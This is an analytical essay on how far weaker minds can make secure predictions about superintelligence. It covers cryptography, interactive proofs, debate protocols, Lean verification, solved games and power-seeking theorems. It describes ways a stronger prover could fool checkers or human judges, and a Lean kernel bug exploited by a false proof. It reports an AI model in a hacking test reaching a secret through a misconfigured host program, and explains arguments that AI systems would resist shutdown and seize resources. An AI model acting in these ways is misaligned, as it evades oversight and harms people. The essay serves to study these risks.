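The one-time pad failed in this way after Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s. American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. If a sender uses the same key twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two original messages, which often contains enough clues to recover both. This didn't contradict Shannon's theorem, which assumes that each key is used only once.

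Software can expose a key without any flaw in the cipher. Soghoian describes Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a popular encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in the ciphers themselves. Hardware can leak keys too, because a chip's timing and power use may depend on the secret numbers it handles. Paoletto writes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that IBM attributes most data breaches to human error.

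Improving the cipher does not fix these other weaknesses. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone gets into a phone and reads the messages stored on it. The chance that this happens within ten years is about 40 per cent, and replacing a good cipher with a perfect one does not change it.

Shannon's theorem also covers only reading the message, not changing it. An attacker who already knows that QUC stands for FRI can replace it with XRH, which the friend will decrypt as MON. She can do this without the key by adding the difference between FRI and MON to QUC, letter by letter. Practical systems therefore add a separate check that nobody has altered the message.

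The friends can safely predict that no superintelligence will learn the day from QUC alone if their key was random and secret and they never use it again. If they use ML-KEM and AES with a 256-bit key instead, their prediction also requires that neither scheme has a practical shortcut. That is a conjecture, and AI systems are now among those trying to refute it. With either method, a superintelligence could still learn the day by getting into one of their phones or persuading one of them to reveal it.

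## Predictions about what a weaker checker can verify

A superintelligence might also tell people things they can't work out for themselves. Complexity theorists have proved that a weaker mind could check a large class of such claims without having to trust the stronger one. This is the clearest case of a weaker mind being sure of something about a stronger one.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a checker with very little. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, a property called completeness. The proof must also be sound, meaning that no prover, whatever its strategy, can convince the checker of a false claim except with some small probability. Because soundness covers every strategy, nobody needs to model the prover's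 mind.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990, lets a checker verify the total of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Take the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = x<sup>2</sup>y + y<sup>2</sup>z + z<sup>2</sup>x

Its three variables have eight settings, and the values at those settings add up to 6. The two sides calculate in a field, a number system that allows adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. This field has 101 elements, the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and counting returns to 0 after 100, so 60 + 48 = 7.

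1. The prover claims that the total is 6.
2. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, which should be what remains of g after adding up over y and z.
3. The checker works out this polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1, and rejects the claim unless the two values add up to 6.
4. The checker picks a random number for x and works out the polynomial there. The result is the new total that the prover has to justify, for a sum with one variable fewer.
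5. They do the same for y and then z. The checker then works out g itself at the three random numbers and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

With an honest prover, the conversation might go like this:

| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next total to justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x<sup>2</sup> + 2x + 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | x = 10 | 19 |
| 2 | y<sup>2</sup> + 99y + 10 | 10 + 9 = 19 | y = 4 | 18 |
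| 3 | 10z<sup>2</sup> + 16z + 97 | 97 + 22 = 18 | z = 7 | 93 |

The checker finds that g(10, 4, 7) is indeed 93 and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 7. The true polynomial for the first round would fail the check, because its values add up to 6, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 2x<sup>2</sup> + 3x + 1. When the checker picks 10, the false polynomial gives 29 instead of 19, so the prover must defend another false total in the next round. The prover avoids detection only if a false polynomial equals the true one at the random number the checker picks. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, because their difference has at most two roots. The chance of avoiding detection is at most 2/101 in each round, and at most 6/101, or about 6 per cent, over all three.

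In general, the error is at most the sum of the degrees in each variable divided by the size of the field (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). When every variable has the same degree, the sum is the number of variables times that degree. A field of size 2<sup>61</sup> would cut the liar's chance in the example to about 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

A checker could add up eight values without help. But if g had 100 variables, each of degree 2, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> values to add, and the checker would need only 100 short polynomials and one evaluation of g. The chance of accepting a false total would be about 9 × 10<sup>−17</sup> in the larger field. A more intelligent prover could not raise that chance, and persuasion would not help, because the checker only does arithmetic.

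The proof does assume that the prover can't predict the random numbers or break into the checker's computer. A prover who knew that the checker would pick 10 could send 2x<sup>2</sup> + 87x + 60. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, as the false claim requires, and its value at 10 is the true one, 19. The prover could then answer honestly in every later round.

### What an unlimited prover can prove

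Adi Shamir extended sum-check to prove IP = PSPACE, a theorem stating that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast checker can verify by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory no greater than a fixed power of the question's length. So a superintelligence that had worked out which side wins a board game of limited length, for example, could prove it to someone who could never have searched all the lines of play.

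The theorem doesn't oblige the prover to help. A superintelligence could refuse to answer, or could choose true claims that leave a misleading impression.

Many practical systems use shorter proofs that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so they depend on hardness conjectures like those behind encryption. The original protocol also needs exact arithmetic, but AI models usually work with rounded numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) extends the protocol to approximate totals. This version catches large errors more reliably than small ones.

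### Putting a person in the checker's place

Most claims that people want to check aren't about polynomials. Someone might ask an AI whether a contract protects her, and the only test may be what a careful person would conclude after reading it. Sum-check can't handle this because its last step needs the value of g at a point such as (10, 4, 7), although the original sum used only 0s and 1s. A person can't supply that value as a formula would, because the point doesn't correspond to any actual question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a judge whose workings nobody can write down.

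One remedy is to add a second prover who argues against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a person, who decides which said the most true and useful things. Suppose one debater claims there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. If the opponent disagrees, the debater must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the opponent says which is wrong. After about 30 halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

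Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle any question in PSPACE. But the judge in the proof is an algorithm, and they called the result an analogy. With people, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they said only experiments could test whether it is. They worried that judges might believe whatever they already thought, or fail to follow an argument whose terms they didn't understand. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Because the judge was a program and not a person with prior beliefs, the experiment tested neither worry.

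A liar can also make refutation impractical. Suppose a debater claims a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes, as in an RSA key. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The liar divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows one of the ten claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also appeared in experiments with human debaters.

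Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that the number of human judgements needn't grow with the length of the argument, and that the honest side needs only a practical amount of computing, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power.

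These theorems assume that a person could have checked the entire argument, given enough time, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. They allow for people who disagree. If a debater says that three quarters of people would call a study flawed and the opponent disputes it, the researchers ask a sample of people and compare the result with the claim. The number of judgements needed is fixed but can still be large. Even if the final answer is no more sensitive to error than each judgement is, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though better constants may be possible. The theorems leave open what happens when the judges are wrong about some questions.

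*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to obfuscated arguments. The opponent gives a probability for each part of the argument and no longer has to find the flaw. If the ten ranges look equally likely to contain the factor, he gives each a 10 per cent chance. The liar scores only by showing that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and she doesn't know where the factor is either.

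An honest debater can provably beat any opponent if she knows the answer to every part of her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works and a sixth of all the studies are worthless, most of the rest still find that it works. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, because one false step can ruin it. The method rejects some true claims because the debater can find no stable argument for them.

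The protection against liars doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. A system that told the truth 999 times and lied on the thousandth question would lose almost nothing on average, even if that question was the one that mattered. The theorem also shows that a good enough opponent exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one, so developers would have to hope that training produced it.

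*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. It returns to a single prover, but requires that the answer stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. A liar then has to falsify many judgements, and spot checks will probably find one. If the liar must falsify at least 10 per cent, 50 random checks will miss them all only about once in 200 attempts. No method of this kind can cover every calculation, because when the answer depends on every judgement, somebody has to check them all.

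All these methods take human judgement as the standard of truth. A system that finds a question people reliably get wrong can use their answer to support a false conclusion without violating any of the theorems. How common such questions are depends on human psychology.

### Proofs that nobody had read

Formal mathematics has its own weak checkers, programs called proof checkers that test every step of a proof. They catch errors like the one in an early version of the 2025 debate theorem, which three of its authors later found and corrected. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the checker mathematicians now use most for this work, and a program in it called the kernel does the checking. The kernel applies the same rules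 whether the proof came from a student or a superintelligence.

OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 were a natural test of how far people could rely on such a program. The day after their release, Aaronson reported that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found OpenAI's proof of it impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Both could still accept the result because the proof came with a Lean certificate, a version that the kernel can check.

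About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. That is weak evidence of Lean's value, since most of the papers had none. The stronger reason to trust the Lean proofs is that a sign error would normally make a step fail.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement the writer intended. Suppose someone enters Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets to say that the numbers must be positive. Lean will accept the one-line disproof 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>, which is valid for the statement as entered. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, but this is usually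 far less work than reading the proof, which they can skip.

The risk is greater when one system writes both the statement and the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of results for which the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean certificates. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends a stricter procedure. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement from permitted axioms. Several independently written kernels then check the proof. In November, Xena noted that nobody had yet run these checks systematically on OpenAI's October papers.

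The kernel is also a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean wrongly accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the underlying bug was fixed one hour after it was reported. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) states that the bug could have fooled even the stricter procedure. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding such bugs, so independent kernels are worth having. They protect less if one proof can exploit a different bug in each, as Kumar demonstrated with two of them.

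In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proofs himself. He is right that a certificate doesn't provide understanding. But the authority is a procedure that anyone can inspect and repeat without having to trust the AI.

A proof can be verified before people understand it. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, the *China Science Daily* reporter 许 (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first refutation of his Exponential Time Hypothesis completely unreadable, although Lean had verified it. Impagliazzo and other outside experts produced a clearer version before the public announcement, and a working group plans one that people can read in full.

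### Claims that nobody can state exactly

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. Suppose a superintelligence designs a bridge. Engineers could demand a formal proof that the calculated stress in every beam stays below a limit under specified loads. If they state the claim to be proved correctly and the checker works, they can rely on the proof without understanding the design or the designer.

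The proof would not show them whether the list of loads was complete or whether the steel would behave as the equations assume. They could test the steel and add loads to the list. But Lean could not check whether the town would be better off with a ferry, because there is no agreed way to state that question mathematically. Somebody would have to judge it, perhaps after hearing a debate, and the superintelligence may be very good at influencing that judgement.

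The prediction that no superintelligence will get a careful checker to accept a false claim is among the most secure in this field when people can state the claim exactly. Otherwise, it rests on an assumption about human minds.

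## Predictions that rest on the rules of games and trade

The rules of the exchange between a checker and a prover limit what any prover can achieve, so the checker can be sure of those limits even when the prover is stronger. The rules of ordinary games can set limits too. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the right replies never loses, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw with her.

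The proof starts from the finished boards, each a win for one side or a draw, and works backwards. On an unfinished board, the player to move chooses the move that leads to her best result, and that becomes the board's result. The empty board's result is a draw, which is the game's value, the result when neither player makes a mistake. Arbital notes that a smarter player may stop being unpredictable in a domain this simple, because people may already know the best play.

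Checkers (draughts) has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that it too is a draw, completing a project that began in 1989. They worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the start until the lines they needed reached those positions. To show that one side can draw, a proof must cover every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each, so the search needed only around 10<sup>14</sup> positions. The search produced a strategy that at least draws against any opponent. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, did the same for Othello, which has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions.

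Knowing who can force a win doesn't help a player who doesn't know the moves. In the board game Hex, the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, because an extra piece never hurts in Hex. But nobody knows the winning moves on large boards, so a person who moved first against a superintelligence would probably lose.

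### Random play against any mind

When both players move at once, an opponent who can predict your move can beat it. Choosing at random removes that danger. Suppose you roll a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors, giving each a one in three chance. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

1. If the opponent plays rock, you are equally likely to win with paper, lose with scissors or draw with rock, so your average score is (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0.
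2. The same calculation gives 0 if the opponent plays paper or scissors.
3. Every strategy only chooses among these three throws, so your average score is 0 against any opponent.

Choosing throws with the die also averages 0 against a weak opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. The proof assumes that the opponent can't see or predict the die. A person who chose her throws by instinct would have no such guarantee, since people fall into patterns that a superintelligence could probably exploit.

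The value of a game can also be bad for one side. Suppose a museum has one night guard and two rooms, with £3 million of paintings in one and £1 million in the other. A thief breaks into one room and takes everything unless the guard is there. If the guard watches the richer room on three nights out of four, chosen at random, the thief can expect £750,000 from either room, and no thief, however clever, can expect more. The thief can also guarantee an average of £750,000 by choosing the richer room at random one time in four. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that such a value exists for every two-player game with a finite number of options in which one side's gains equal the other's losses.

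Poker players hide information as well as choosing at random. In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. On average it loses less than a thousandth of a big blind (the game's basic stake) per hand to the best possible opponent. Someone who played perfectly against it for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and twelve hours a day, would play about 61 million hands and still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

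### How much skill can make up for a worse position

A game's value is its result under perfect play, but people make mistakes, so a stronger player can win from a position that is lost in theory. Chess players test this by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without one or more pieces.

According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the best chess programs couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving them odds. (Grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more.) The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has since done so. The table combines results from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Draws count as half a point.

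| Leela plays without | Opponents | Time for each person | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players | Blitz (a few minutes) | 88% of 16 games |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% of 14 games |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
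| A rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
| A queen, while the opponent gives up a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% of 34 games |

Xiong was the only player to beat Leela in the last of these contests, which ended in March 2026. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games in it at that time limit, and only one other player came close to an even score.

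People do much better against Leela at rook odds when they have more time to think. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games, although the opponents were different. A player rated nearly 600 points above an opponent normally scores about 97 per cent. Leela played quickly in both cases, so the extra time helped only the people. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. The best human players are rated above 2800, so they should still beat Leela at either handicap if they have enough time.

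Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until the opponent makes a mistake. In the slow games, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92. It also avoids even exchanges because, as Kaufman explains, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than by 5 to 4.

These results support the prediction that a superintelligence could defeat people who started with more resources, but they don't show how large a disadvantage it could overcome. A player with only a king can never deliver checkmate, so no amount of skill can win at that handicap. The results may also overstate Leela's strength. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts Leela's online games by handicap and rating, the statistics are probably biased in Leela's favour.

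Leela also had far more practice than a system might get in a real conflict. Its developers trained and tuned versions for odds play, and those versions had played more than a million online games by December 2025. Earlier programs were far better than any person at ordinary chess, but they were poor at recovering from a disadvantage against people. A superintelligence might learn faster or rehearse in simulation, but it would not get a million trial games in a conflict with humanity.

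In chess, the weaker player also can't call in allies or switch off the opponent's computer, and the stronger one can't recruit the other side's pieces. Options like these could help either side in a war, so its odds can't be calculated from a chess result.

### Moves that the rules leave out

A game's value is guaranteed only if the analysis covers every possible move. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists moves outside the rules that a real chess player could make, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent or switching pieces while nobody is looking. The museum's thief could likewise bribe the guard and empty both rooms. Von Neumann's theorem would still be true, but the £750,000 limit would no longer apply.

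*Rich domain* defines a setting as rich, relative to our intelligence, if it has too many irregular strategies for us to search and we can't easily rule out outcomes from what we know of how it works. It ranks settings from the least rich, purely mathematical noughts and crosses, to the whole real world. Noughts and crosses between real people ranks above mathematical Go because the players can cheat.

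A small change to a game's rules can change the result of perfect play. Rule sets for the board game Go, for example, ban different kinds of repetition. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, studied a rule that forbids recreating any earlier arrangement of the whole board. On a board of 4 by 7 points, perfect play gives the first player a win by 28 points under a simpler rule, but by only 12 under this one. Nearly all the other boards they compared had the same result under both rules, so checking only those might have suggested that the difference never mattered.

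AI systems have already used moves that a test's designers didn't intend. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its o1-preview model in 2024. The model had to break into a server and read a secret text, but the server failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control program on the machine that ran the test and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the secret. A proof that nobody could break into the original server would not have prevented this.

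### Would trade protect people?

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to people who want faster AI development and expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light. A system that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share if it left a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford, though that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

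Some people answer that humanity could pay for its sunlight through trade. They rely on the economist David Ricardo's 1817 principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a farmer and a superintelligence's robot can each spend a day growing food or repairing solar panels.

| | Food in a day | Repairs in a day | Food given up for each repair |
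|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 4 kg | 2 | 2 kg |
| Robot | 30 kg | 10 | 3 kg |

If the farmer makes two repairs and sells them for 2.5 kg of food each, she gets 5 kg, which is 1 kg more than she could have grown. The robot would have given up 6 kg to make those repairs itself, so it also gains 1 kg. Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning and works through a similar example with hot dogs and buns.

The theorem shows that both sides can do better by trading than they would alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the farmer will earn enough to live on. Suppose she needs 2 kg of food a day, and the robot improves until it can make 100 repairs a day. It could now grow only 0.3 kg of food in the time a repair takes, so it will give her no more than that for each one. She could go back to growing food, but if she rents her field, the landlord may let it to the superintelligence for a higher rent. Her two repairs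 would then earn at most 0.6 kg a day. Selling them would still be better than earning nothing, but she would starve. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, whose work was not always worth the hay they needed to survive once cars arrived.

If the farmer owns the field, she is safe only as long as the superintelligence can't take it or chooses not to. In the original example, the superintelligence gains 1 kg a day by trading with her. If the field were worth 10 kg a day to it as a site for solar panels, it would do better by taking the field, as long as doing so used up less than 9 kg a day. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always find trade with Native Americans more profitable than taking their land.

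An economist could defend the trade claim by arguing that a superintelligence's time is scarce too, though this depends on chips remaining scarce. Suppose an hour on its best chip produces research worth $1,000, and a company's accounts would take it six minutes. Doing them would cost it $100 of research, so it would gain by paying a person $50 instead. But if it kept building chips until an extra hour of computing was worth only the $2 it cost to provide, doing the accounts itself would cost it 20 cents.

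The economist could also argue that using force takes a lot of resources, and that many AI systems might depend on the same property laws as people. If one system robbed people, the others might punish it to avoid being robbed next. This could protect people even from systems that didn't care about them, unless the systems agreed to respect only one another's property, as colonial powers often did.

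Yudkowsky's objections show that comparative advantage can't guarantee our survival, but they don't show that a superintelligence would take Earth's sunlight. It would do so only if it wanted the extra energy and cared too little about people to give it up. By his figures, human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system that cared about people even slightly might therefore leave them enough to live on. The prediction that superintelligences will spare us depends on an assumption about minds, unless someone can ensure that a system would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources.

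## Predictions that a capable system will seek power and resources

Whether a superintelligence would take Earth's sunlight depends on its goals. Some writers think the specific goals hardly matter, because almost any goal would give it a reason to gather energy, keep running and stop people from interfering. They base this prediction on the logic of choice rather than psychology.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference, that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. His talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its play, and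 to stop anyone changing its goal to draughts. Omohundro thought the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though it would not need to fear death or be greedy to do so.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the argument more general. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He then argued that survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources help with a wide range of final goals. This claim, known as instrumental convergence, underlies his prediction of a wave of colonisation. Even a system that wanted only to have exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if it could do so without giving up anything else it valued.

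Bostrom also listed exceptions. A system might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises, and a system that arrived late might find that rivals already owned all the valuable resources. He added that we could predict which instrumental goals a superintelligence would pursue but not what it would do to achieve them, which is consistent with Vinge's law.

### The cost of inconsistent preferences

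The argument assumes that an advanced system will pursue its goals consistently. Omohundro defended this assumption with an example of what economists call a money pump. In it, an agent prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis. If the agent has $3,000 and pays $100 for each move, it runs out of money after ten circuits. An agent that gave each city a score and moved only to cities with higher scores would move at most twice.

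Omohundro expected rivals to exploit such flaws, and self-improving systems to remove them in advance. He thought a system would eventually maximise expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number, called its utility, and choosing the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Bostrom was more cautious, pointing out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet.

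The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a deeper objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But their theorem doesn't imply that an agent that fails to meet a condition will lose anything.

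Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would choose the egg if you added a dollar to it. Many people still couldn't choose, so they have a gap in their preferences, which violates completeness.

A money pump can exploit such a gap. Suppose a woman has an egg and a dollar, and has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar. She swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, because she has already given up the egg and the dollar. The rule protects her from every pump of this kind, and if she knows what trades are coming, it never makes her act against a preference.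 The most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. This is mostly a dispute about words. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. The request is fair, but a lack of examples would not prove that every advanced system has complete preferences.

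Another reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Thornley's rule partly does this, because once the woman has given up the egg and the dollar, she acts as if she preferred the album to the egg alone.

An agent with a preferential gap between running for a day and running for a year might not pay even a dollar for the longer run. But an agent can have many such gaps and still want more resources, just as someone who can't choose between two gifts can still want both. Thornley's objection therefore defeats the claim that avoiding sure losses forces every advanced system to maximise expected utility, but it leaves open whether most systems would seek power.

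### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked which choices are best for most goals, assuming that an agent pursues its goal as well as possible. They represented a goal as a reward function, which scores each state the agent could be in.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in the library or the garden. Its score depends only on its final state, and the three possible final states score 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

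| Score for off | Score for library | Score for garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best under four of the six reward functions. If the robot had nine rooms to choose from instead of two, staying on would be best under nine tenths of the reward functions.

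The pattern doesn't depend on the particular scores. If a reward function makes switching off the best move, swapping its scores for "off" and "library" gives a function that makes staying on the best move. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour staying on as favour switching off, even before we count those that favour the garden. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for any decision in which one branch contains a copy of the other branch's options.

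The paper measures the power of a position by the best score the agent could reach from it, averaged over possible goals. In the example, being off has a power of 2 and being on has about 2.67, because a robot that is on can choose the higher of two scores. A move that leads to more power is not by definition more likely to be best. An appendix gives cases in which it is less likely to be, because gaining power can be a detour.

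The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that a weaker assumption is enough. If the robot ends up in its favourite state only 80 per cent of the time, and in each of the others 10 per cent of the time, it still switches itself off in only a third of cases, averaged over the six reward functions.

The theorem also assumes a symmetrical spread of goals, so that swapping the scores of two states never makes a goal more or less likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges this assumption with a problem he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state with ten harmless ones, in each of which the robot counts sheep in a different way and can never leave. Ten of the twelve final states are now dreams, so by the same counting, five sixths of goals favour going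 to sleep. Designers could make real systems safe by offering them dreams if those systems would behave like that. But Thorstad argues that if real systems would treat the ten dreams as much the same, we can learn little about what they will do by counting states.

A defender could reply that developers train systems to change things in the outside world, so a trained system would give all ten dreams the same score. The dreams would then count as one state, and two thirds of goals would again favour staying on. This is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about what training produces, which the theorem doesn't prove.

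Thorstad's other example is about a man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the scores he gives these two options would make him a robber, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, many other swaps would make him a criminal. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't set his values by shuffling scores.

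### Taking resources from places it does not care about

The prediction covers acquiring resources as well as staying switched on. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models when an agent would take resources from a region whose fate doesn't matter to it. It proves that the agent will do so whenever taking them yields more resources than it uses up and the surplus makes a better result possible elsewhere.

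Their simplest example is a universe made of bits. Destroying a bit yields one unit of energy, and one unit of energy can turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains three 0s. People live in another region of three bits. If the agent leaves their region alone, it has to destroy one of its own bits to change another and ends up with a single 1. If it destroys the people's three bits, it can turn all three of its own 0s into 1s.

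The agent will still interfere even if it cares a little about the people's region. As long as the best and worst states of that region differ by less than the value of two 1s, every optimal plan takes something from it. Caring more isn't enough to protect the people either, because an agent that valued 1s in their region would change their 0s to 1s, even if the people had wanted a pattern of both.

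Benson-Tilsen and Soares, like Yudkowsky, reject the idea that a superintelligence would ignore Earth because space contains far more resources. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. A system that could use more energy would take this sunlight as well as the energy in space, unless it wasn't worth the resources needed to collect it.

In the model, the agent always finds the best plan, and rivals appear only as part of its environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model doesn't show that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous. It applies to systems that try to maximise something, and they suggest that designers could build systems that don't.

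### What random goals do and do not favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumed for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be random, and found less convergence than Bostrom had. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. The system is no more likely to take a resource than to leave it, because it might care about the act itself as well as its results.

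Gallow found that a system with random desires would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, often towards keeping its desires unchanged, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose such a system sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite in only one case in five, so it will probably wait.

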